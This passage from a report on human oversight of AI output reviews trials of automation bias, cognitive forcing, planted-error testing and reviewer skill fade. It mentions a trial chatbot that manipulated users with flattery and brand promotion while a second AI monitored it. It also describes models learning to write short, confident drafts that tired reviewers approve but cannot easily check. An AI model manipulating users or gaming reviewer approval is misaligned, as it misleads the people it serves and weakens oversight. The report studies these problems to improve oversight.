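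AI summaries swayed people more when they came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only the reviews could override a first impression left by the other source. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The task was to choose garbage bags for a friend, which is very different from investigating an intrusion, but the trial suggests that an analyst should look at the logs before reading a summary of them.

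Everyone rated the product at every stage, so the trial tested the order of reading rather than the effect of writing a judgement down. People can still rely too much on advice after making an initial judgement. In Bo and colleagues' trial, all participants answered first, but those who saw ordinary advice still switched to a wrong answer in 56% of the cases where bad advice contradicted them. No group saw the advice from the start, so the trial can't show how much worse participants would have done without answering first.

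The procedure needs no answer key, and its records let a supervisor count how often each analyst changes a judgement after seeing the AI's, and in which direction. If an analyst changes it every time, the first judgement may have become a formality. But the count can't show whether the changes were right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well while "merely complying with the system".

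Doing the work before seeing the AI's version can use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A security centre with hundreds of alerts a day would not have time to do this for every alert. A safety team that analyses one robot over several months would, and working in that order scored highest in Siddique's model, provided that managers didn't shorten the schedule.

### Cognitive forcing

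Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an output. Medicine has long used such steps, including checklists and pauses in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

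In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In the forcing versions, participants had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary versions followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing versions followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who worked without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing versions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in the ordinary versions.

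Across all the questions, accuracy was almost the same with the ordinary version (56%) and the forcing versions (57%). Because a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from roughly 72% to 67%, the same trade-off as in Bo and colleagues' trial. The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so these results give no basis for preferring a delay to a recorded judgement.

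Participants found the forcing versions more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding mental work found the best ingredient and substitute more often with forcing, while others showed no clear gain on this harder measure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research in which such people also benefited more from explanations given without a recommendation. Analysts at the end of a night shift may not want to do extra thinking, whatever their personality.

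Later findings are mixed. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give language models, cites findings that forcing can make automation bias worse. Two trials from 2026 combined forcing with challenges to the AI's reasoning.

### Challenges written by an AI

Few reviewers have a colleague free to challenge every draft, so some designers use AI to do it. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) trial, 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their decisions with flattery, brand promotion and other manipulative tactics. A second AI monitored the conversation and, when it detected manipulation, showed some participants a warning they could dismiss. Others had to write a reply to the warning before they could continue.

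Participants without any protection followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, and those who saw the simple warning followed 53.7%. In one decision, half of the unprotected participants chose a more expensive hotel with a lower rating, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning. Participants who had to write a reply followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Requiring the reply had no detectable benefit, but the groups were too small to show that it did harm.

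The trial's main measure was whether people would flag the manipulation, and no version of the system significantly improved that. Four in five participants never flagged anything. The warning apparently changed what people did without making them better at recognising manipulation, so it may not help them when the second AI misses it. During the trial, the second AI's labels for which messages were manipulative matched the script only about 80% of the time.

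*AI Watchdog* also raises the concern that a warning system is a second source of persuasion and needs independent checks. The trial counted only recommendations that the chatbot was pushing, so it can't show whether warnings also put people off good recommendations. For a water utility, a second AI would be most useful if it read the access log directly. If it saw only the first AI's summary, it could criticise the reasoning but would miss the login.

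*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested challenges on longer, more open-ended work. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council minutes. Three of the plans had planted errors: a wrong step, a missing step and several irrelevant ones. One group chose or wrote down an assumption behind a step in the plan, using questions written by GPT-4o. Another considered what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

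No group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed" in how often they accepted flawed drafts, which is the comparison that matters to a team deciding whether to add a step at all. According to the paper's abstract, the assumption questions nevertheless "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them did accept flawed drafts significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" questions.

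The paper's two analyses of accuracy also conflict. In the raw figures, the group with the assumption questions gave the most accurate feedback. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. Feedback on drafts with planted errors was also more accurate in the model but less accurate in the raw figures. One possible explanation is that the model's results describe inaccurate feedback, in which case they would favour the assumption questions. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the trial is weak evidence for or against the assumption questions.

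Participants reported about the same mental effort in all four groups. They thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the people who answered them overrelied on the AI the most. Neither this trial nor *AI Watchdog* tested an AI that challenges the user's reasoning. Such an AI might help an operator who has already settled on the wrong explanation.

### Statements of uncertainty

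An assistant can show uncertainty with a percentage, a coloured bar, highlighted words or a sentence about what it doesn't know. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and found no significant difference compared with showing an explanation alone.

Highlighting reduced overreliance when people answered Bo and colleagues' LSAT questions. When people estimated the contents of the jars, however, it cut the share who fully adopted good advice from 47% to 30%. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. Part of the problem may be that the highlighting is based on the probability the model gave each word. A low probability means that the model could easily have chosen a different word, often only because the same point can be phrased in several ways. A model can also give a high probability to every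 word of a false statement.

Showing uncertainty as a percentage is the one design that depends heavily on an answer key. To verify what "80% confident" means, someone has to collect many such statements and check that about four in five were right. Nobody can do that for the hazards of a new robot. A team without known outcomes would do better to have the assistant name specific gaps in its information, because people can check those directly. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) suggests messages like "Training data did not include this device type". At the water utility, "no work order found for the 02:05 login" would give the operator more information than "70% confident".

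### Why explanations often fail

People often don't examine the explanations that are meant to help them spot an AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a language model was. In Bono's phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts accepted an explanation that he had copied from a harmless email.

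Adding a written analysis to AI advice doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Some also received a language model's analysis of the case, either all at once or in stages. Neither version significantly changed their accuracy, their overreliance or how often they rejected good advice.

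Effort is part of the reason. Bo and colleagues cite research which found that people ignore explanations that are harder to understand than the task itself. An explanation is most useful when it makes checking an answer much easier than working it out. "This file matches known malware" is easy to check if the analyst can compare the two files in seconds. But to check three paragraphs on why an adversary probably won't attack before spring, the analyst would have to redo the assessment.

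An explanation can also repeat the omission that made the output wrong. If the water operator asked why the assistant suspected a sensor fault, the assistant could truthfully mention the late reading and the storm but still leave out the login.

Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts using four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with confidence bars, 71% with short written reasons, 78% with "what if" explanations, which showed how the AI's verdict would change if a fact about the alert were different, and 82% with a combined display that let people open more detail. The "what if" explanations took the most mental effort and the most time, at 21 seconds per alert compared with 17 for written reasons.

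Each figure comes from only 96 judgements. The trial had no group without explanations, and Rajhans doesn't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the gains may not reflect a drop in overreliance. Rajhans's "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire score that rises with trust, whether or not the AI deserved it. The students were more likely to accept the written reasons uncritically, which is a warning for teams that train junior staff with a fluent assistant.

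### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, partly in response to the failures of explanations. The AI gives the evidence for and against each hypothesis the person wants to consider, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. A person who suspects an intruder can ask what supports and what contradicts that idea, then ask the same about a sensor fault.

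In the paper, Miller argues for the approach but doesn't test it on users. Singh and colleagues adopted it for ContextBuddy, which displayed the evidence for and against each type of attack. They used it in every round of the trial, so the results can't show whether it helped.

Language models can write a plausible case for almost anything, so in this design two neat columns may make a weak hypothesis look like a serious rival to a strong one. The models may also miss facts. In Li and colleagues' test with the fictional terrorist plot, GPT-4 covered many hypotheses but few of the facts. A sensible precaution is to require each piece of evidence to link to a log entry or document that the person can open.

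Intelligence agencies have a much older method of this kind, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop them from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

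In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a test of the method with 50 intelligence analysts. The test problem had a defensible answer because the correct probabilities followed from the information given. The researchers randomly assigned some of the analysts to use the method. These analysts had been trained in it but didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced bias towards a first idea was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

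One weakness of the table is that it encourages people to count items of evidence even when they differ greatly in importance. Three faint hints against a hypothesis may matter less than one reliable measurement in its favour. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well should not change anyone's mind, however striking it is. An AI that fills in the table would save analysts some work, but they would still have to weigh the evidence, and they might think they had already done so once the table was complete.

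### The water utility, step by step

Suppose the water utility redesigns its assistant so that the operator sees the evidence without a verdict, records a judgement, and then compares several hypotheses.

At 02:40 the screen shows a list of the night's events in order. The list is generated by fixed rules and includes every remote login, late reading, change of setting and unusual dose. This time the operator sees the contractor's login next to the late reading and the raised dose. The assistant can explain an entry if asked, but it can't remove one. The operator writes down that the dose and the login need an explanation, and decides not to close the alarm yet.

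The operator has to enter a judgement before the assistant gives its view. The operator writes, "Dirty storm water using up chlorine, 60%. Sensor fault, 30%. Someone changed the dose, 10%. Check chlorine at the outlet." This takes about a minute. The assistant then answers "probable sensor fault", citing the storm and the late reading. The operator had already considered both, so the verdict adds no new evidence. The operator leaves the percentages unchanged and decides to look for evidence that would distinguish the three explanations.

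The operator then asks the assistant what each explanation predicts. The assistant produces a table that links each row to the live reading or log entry.

| What to check | Sensor reads too low | Storm water uses up chlorine | Someone raised the target dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at the outlet | Above normal | Near normal | Above normal |
| Downstream sensor | Lower than the outlet suggests | Agrees with the outlet | Agrees with the outlet |
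| Target setting for chlorine | Unchanged | Unchanged | Raised |
| Late reading at 02:30 | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first three rows help, but the last doesn't, because readings come in late in every storm. The operator opens the links and finds that chlorine is near normal at the outlet, the two sensors agree and the target hasn't changed. They write "storm water, 85%" and decide to leave the pump alone.

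Storm water explains the dose, but not why someone used the contractor's account at two in the morning. An intruder might not have changed anything yet, or might have tampered with the readings on the screen. The operator disables the account, phones the contractor and keeps the control network connected. The operator also writes down that if the target moves or another unexpected account logs in, they will isolate the network and send someone to the works.

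The security analyst who wanted to isolate the network at once might still disagree, and no one may ever know who was right. But the operator has now seen the login, and a colleague can use the written record to question the decision in the morning. The designs could also fail here if the operator's first guess shaped how they read the table, or if the assistant left out a fourth explanation, such as a leaking valve. No trial has tested the three steps together.

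The whole process might take five minutes, so an operator who repeated it for forty alarms in one night would need more than three hours. The utility would have to reserve it for alarms with certain triggers, such as an unexplained login or a change in the chlorine dose, and choose those triggers before the storm.

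## Training, hidden tests and second reviews

Even with a better screen, the water utility's operators may stop opening the logs after six quiet months, or be unable to run the works if the assistant goes down. Both depend on how the utility trains its staff, tests them and divides the work between them. Airports, airlines, process plants and hospitals tried such measures long before anyone used language models, and researchers have measured some of the results.

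### Practising with a system that fails

Many organisations tell staff only that AI makes mistakes. Bono told his analysts exactly how often the phishing agent was wrong, and nearly half of them still let an attack through. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told it can.

In the experiment, 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check tank levels and gas flows themselves by clicking on each one. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, about half of the students used an aid that worked perfectly. For the rest, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, and an experimenter gave them feedback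 so that they noticed the failures.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% did not notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning, and failure training gives people that experience when nothing is at stake. Each group had only about ten students, but the gap at the first miss is unlikely to be due to chance.

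However, practice made the students more careful only about the type of error they had practised with. Students who had practised with missed alarms checked more readings while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system any more closely between alarms.

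A water operator who has practised on summaries that omit logins may therefore learn to open the access log but still accept "sensor fault" when the readings contradict it. Training must cover each way the assistant can fail, which is harder with a language model than with an aid that has two functions. It must also teach people what the evidence means. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis.

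*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The spacecraft experiment supports that view for commission errors but not for omission errors. But Bahner and colleagues tested the students straight after training, so nobody knows whether the improvement would have lasted a month. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures have a stronger effect on how people use it than its good performance has. This gives some hope that the improvement would last through a period without failures, but exposing people to occasional new failures seems safer.

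### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports already test their screeners every day with *threat image projection* (TIP), which inserts new fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags. They do this because almost no bag contains a bomb or a gun, people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and a screener who lets a knife through will probably never hear about it. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was preparing to introduce TIP, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

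*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method worked at one European airport. The software added a recorded X-ray image of a weapon, at a random position, to the images of about 3% of bags. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button. If the item was fictional, a message appeared at once, and the screener had to check the image again with the item removed, since the bag might also contain a real weapon. If the software had added nothing, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives. The software also recorded every fictional threat that a screener missed.

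The researchers analysed 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners over four years. They wanted to know how many events it takes to tell a good screener from a lucky one, since some fictional threats are much easier to spot than others. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images weren't too easy. That is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long:

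new reliability = (k × old reliability) / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If reliability is 0.7 at 100 events, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 events and reaching 0.9 about 390. The average screener had about 34 events a month, so the airport would need roughly five months of data for 0.8 and eleven for 0.9.

TIP scores also give some indication of how well screeners detect real threats. In nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport, screeners who did better on TIP were more likely to catch prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. An earlier project found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

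One weakness of threat image projection is that some images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon was badly placed, for example cutting through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would hide it there, for example a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners might learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Their hit rate averaged 88% at this airport, which probably overstates the share of real weapons they would find.

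The usual score also ignores false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would get 100%. Neither study compared screeners with and without TIP. The studies show that TIP can measure attention, but the claim that it sustains attention is based mostly on other research into rare targets and feedback.

Managers can also use TIP results to decide how long screeners should work without a break. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, although, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster. A security operations centre could plant errors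 in AI verdicts to find out when during a night shift its analysts stop catching them.

### Planting an error in a draft assessment

TIP works because the airport knows which weapons are fictional, even though it doesn't know which bags contain real ones. The same method could work for assessments that nobody can prove right or wrong.

Suppose an intelligence team uses an assistant to draft an assessment of who broke into a port's computers. To test the reviewer, the team leader removes one document from the assistant's copy of the case file but leaves it in the reviewer's. The document reports that anyone can buy the intruders' software online. The assistant writes a fluent draft that blames a neighbouring state, partly because that state's agencies have used the software. The reviewer passes the test by noticing that the draft doesn't account for the report.

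The leader could plant an unsupported inference by changing "the intruders used the same software as in March" to "the intruders are the group that struck in March". The reviewer would pass by asking what supports the changed claim. The leader can score the review without knowing who broke in, because overreliance means accepting a claim that the available evidence would have shown to be wrong or unsupported, and the leader knows what that evidence was.

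When the reviewer has finished, the leader reveals the planted error and the reviewer checks a complete draft, just as a screener checks the bag again. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, as the airport's screeners did, but not where they are. The leader should also count how often reviewers object to sound drafts, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

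Teams doing open-ended work handle far fewer cases than an airport does. A team that makes 200 assessments a year and plants an error in 3% of them gets six results a year, so it would take about 17 years to collect 100. The number of results needed would differ from the airport's, but probably not by enough to make individual scores fair. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data and using a large, representative library of threats. A small team would do better to pool its members' results and use them to improve its procedures than to rank people.

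A planted error could also reach someone who acts on it. At an airport, the fictional gun disappears when the screener responds, but people forward draft reports, copy paragraphs into other reports and quote them in meetings. If the reviewer misses the error, a minister could read that a neighbouring state attacked the port. The team could prevent most such leaks by planting errors in closed cases mixed in with live ones, or by having the software block the draft's release until someone other than the reviewer has replaced the error. Nobody should plant an error in a live alarm at a water utility, where the operator may act within minutes.

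Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real error as "probably just the test". Screeners avoid this because staff search a flagged bag whenever the software has added nothing to the image. A security team would likewise need to treat every objection as real until somebody confirms otherwise.

Staff may learn to spot the planted errors rather than the assistant's own. If the leader deletes a sentence by hand, staff may notice the gap. The leader can avoid this by removing the document before the assistant writes the draft, so that the whole text is the assistant's. The leader also has to vary the kind of error, because Bahner and colleagues' students learned to catch only the kind they had practised on. Ideally, the library would draw on mistakes the assistant has actually made, which a team can collect by comparing samples of the assistant's work with the full evidence.

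The tests could also distort reviewers' trust in the assistant. If the assistant omits something important from one draft in 200 and the leader plants an error in 3% of drafts, about six out of every seven errors are planted. That keeps reviewers alert, but someone who mistakes the rate of planted errors for the assistant's own error rate may start rejecting good drafts. The leader can reduce this risk by saying which errors were planted and reporting the assistant's own rate separately.

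Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose similar tests for people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is tired. Suppose a rested reviewer misses 20% of planted errors, a tired one misses 50%, and reviewers are tired a tenth of the time. After a miss, the chance that the reviewer is tired is only about 22%. A ten-minute break does little harm if the reviewer isn't tired, but compulsory retraining should require more evidence.

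### Does skill fade?

Planted errors can show that reviewers have stopped checking, but not whether they could do the work alone. Pilots who rely on automation have faced the same question for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewing a hazard analysis is almost entirely mental work, so the pilots' retained manual skills give little reassurance that reviewers would keep the skills they need.

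The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date. The doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The decline could plausibly have been between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

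The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

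The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them.

The results with AI add to this doubt. In 20 randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet in Poland the rate with AI was 25.3%, below the doctors' 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it. But if the patients examined after AI was introduced had fewer adenomas, that would also lower the rates both with and without AI.

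A later Norwegian trial found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the last figure was about the same as the first, so the less experienced doctors did better with AI but did not clearly learn from it.

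Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit Osmani's suggestion that habits change, so that doctors who are used to having help look less carefully but can still do the job. A supervisor could test this by telling staff that the AI will be off for a month and checking whether performance recovers before they have had much practice.

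*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 literature review, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. The risk is plausible for security analysts and safety engineers, but its size is unknown.

### Scheduled work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The Polish centres were already alternating, and did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the AI did cause the decline, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

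The alternating days may have lacked the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill, because switching off the AI doesn't provide it. A security team could use its unassisted sessions to work through closed incidents whose causes investigators later established. A safety team could analyse an old design and compare the hazards it finds with the failures customers reported over the following ten years. These cases are easier to score than the team's current work, so they test only part of the skill, but they let people practise searching for evidence, which they skip when they start from a summary.

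If AI saved a team as much time on every alert as it did in the Cloud Security Alliance's trial, working without it one day in ten would reduce the number of alerts the team handled by only about 5 or 6%. The larger worry is that unaided staff may miss something the AI would have caught. On live cases, the assistant can therefore run in the background and show its answer after the analyst has recorded one, which also reveals how often the two differ.

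Newcomers need more of this practice than their seniors because they have no earlier skill to preserve. The Norwegian trial gives managers reason to doubt that junior staff are learning just because they do better with an assistant. The utility could have new operators interpret the logs on their own for several months before giving them summaries, and have everyone run the works by hand in a planned exercise twice a year.

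### When two people read the same draft

Organisations often add a second reviewer to important decisions. But two people who read the same AI draft are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they start from the same framing and omissions. If the draft leaves out a relevant login, for example, neither reviewer sees it. The second reviewer may also take the first one's signature as further evidence that nothing is wrong.

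Experiments on older automation give little reason to expect a colleague to correct automation bias. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the bias affects teams as well as individuals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that professional two-person crews in a flight simulator were prone to it. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify the automated information made a detectable difference. However, both pilots saw the same displays, so the experiment is weak evidence about a second person who works separately.

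Bono's phishing trial can be used to roughly estimate what such a person could add. On emails that the agent had labelled "not malicious", analysts who didn't see the label missed 17% of attacks and raised false alarms on 35% of harmless emails. The first row of the table gives the rates for analysts who saw the label, and the other rows show what would happen if a team investigated every email that either analyst flagged.

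| Who reads the email | Attack missed | False alarm on a harmless email |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst who sees the label | 46% | 14% |
| Two who see it and always agree | 46% | 14% |
| Two who see it and make independent mistakes | 21% | 26% |
| One who sees it and one who doesn't, with independent mistakes | 8% | 44% |

A real pair of analysts who both see the label would fall between the second and third rows. The last row is also optimistic, because some emails are hard for everybody. Even so, hiding the label from the second analyst could make a large difference.

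At the trial's error rate, each additional attack caught by having a blind second analyst review emails the agent marked harmless would come with about 15 extra false alarms. It would also take about an hour and a half of that analyst's time, if they worked as fast as those who saw the labels. If only 1% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, those figures would rise to about 78 false alarms and eight hours. Few teams could do this for every email, but many could do it for a random sample and for accounts with access to critical systems.

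In hazard analysis, a blind second assessment may take weeks and is harder to interpret. Siddique's five engineers drew five different fault trees without any AI, so a disagreement with the second engineer doesn't prove that the AI misled the first. A team needs to know how often two unaided engineers disagree. If they agree on 70% of hazards when working alone and 95% when starting from the same draft, the draft is probably influencing which hazards they find. The team still wouldn't know whether the draft improves or worsens their judgement, but it could examine the hazards that only the unaided engineers named.

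The second person has to receive the original evidence, not just the summary and a blank form. The day after a storm, an engineer at the water utility could read the raw logs from one night and write an account of what happened before opening the assistant's summary and the operator's notes. This would come too late to change that night's decision, but it would both check the assistant's summary for omissions and give the engineer unaided practice, which makes the hours easier to justify.

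### Time, authority and blame

Even a skilled reviewer with the right evidence may not know what the job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had marked students' work before. An AI had graded 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

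Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this hopeless, and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Some weren't sure whether they were supposed to grade or to oversee, or who would be responsible for mistakes. One participant said that a person had to be responsible for the grade and "we can't say it is the AI".

The participants then designed screens that grouped and sorted the answers so that overseers could concentrate on borderline students or unusual answers. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because the buttons encouraged people to check everything. Participants also suggested separating the task of finding errors from that of correcting them. They wanted to discuss odd cases with colleagues, which would help an emergency manager who works alone.

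Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors anyone caught, so the workshops are evidence of how oversight feels rather than which design works. Some of the ideas could backfire. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least confident answers, but an overseer who reviewed only those would never see its confident mistakes. Sorting by confidence is safer if the overseer also reviews a random sample of the rest.

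Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people who have training, time and clear responsibilities. A manager then has to decide whether a reviewer should approve each output, look for particular kinds of error or check a sample, and work out whether the reviewer has enough time to do it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people monitor automation poorly when they have to attend to other tasks at the same time. A security analyst who must clear 60 alerts an hour has one minute for each, even if the written procedure requires a longer check.

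People also need to be able to disagree with an AI without being penalised. Allan Tucker, another researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, imagined an expert who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the AI can feel less risky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. It also recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of agreements. A tired reviewer has an incentive to agree if only disagreement requires a written reason.

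*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports experimental evidence that people using an imperfect automated aid made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But a manager can't hold an analyst accountable for accuracy if nobody learns which decisions were right. The manager can still ask whether the analyst opened the access log, considered another explanation and recorded what would change the decision. These standards are weaker because an analyst can meet them without thinking, but planted errors would show whether the analyst's checks find anything.

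Mitchell and colleagues want incentives that reward careful review, and overseers who don't benefit when an output is approved. For example, a water operator whose bonus depends on uninterrupted remote control has a reason to accept "sensor fault" as the explanation. They also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention, such as taking no more time over complex cases than simple ones, or no longer asking for more evidence when the stakes are high.

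Such records are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. An analyst who knows that managers track review times can leave the page open without reading it. A falling rate of disagreement is ambiguous too, because the assistant may have improved. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test the measures together.

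They also describe how careless reviews could make the assistant itself worse. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of quality and train the next version on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, the model may learn to write that way, which makes its drafts easier to approve and harder to check. A team that shares its reviewers' decisions with a vendor could reduce this risk by leaving out decisions by anyone who has recently missed several planted errors.

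## Incidents in which people followed or rejected a system

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and officials discovered the mistake only shortly before the planned boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

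Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises the account CNN's sources gave. The analyst, who worked at Special Operations Command, had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and produced the wrong conclusion. The analyst used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, then circulated it. Commanders treated it like any other report and began planning to intercept the ship.

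### What is known about the Chinese ship

CNN had more sources for some of these claims than for others, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them, along with another person, said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". All the sources were anonymous, and the remark about a war is a guess at what China would have done.

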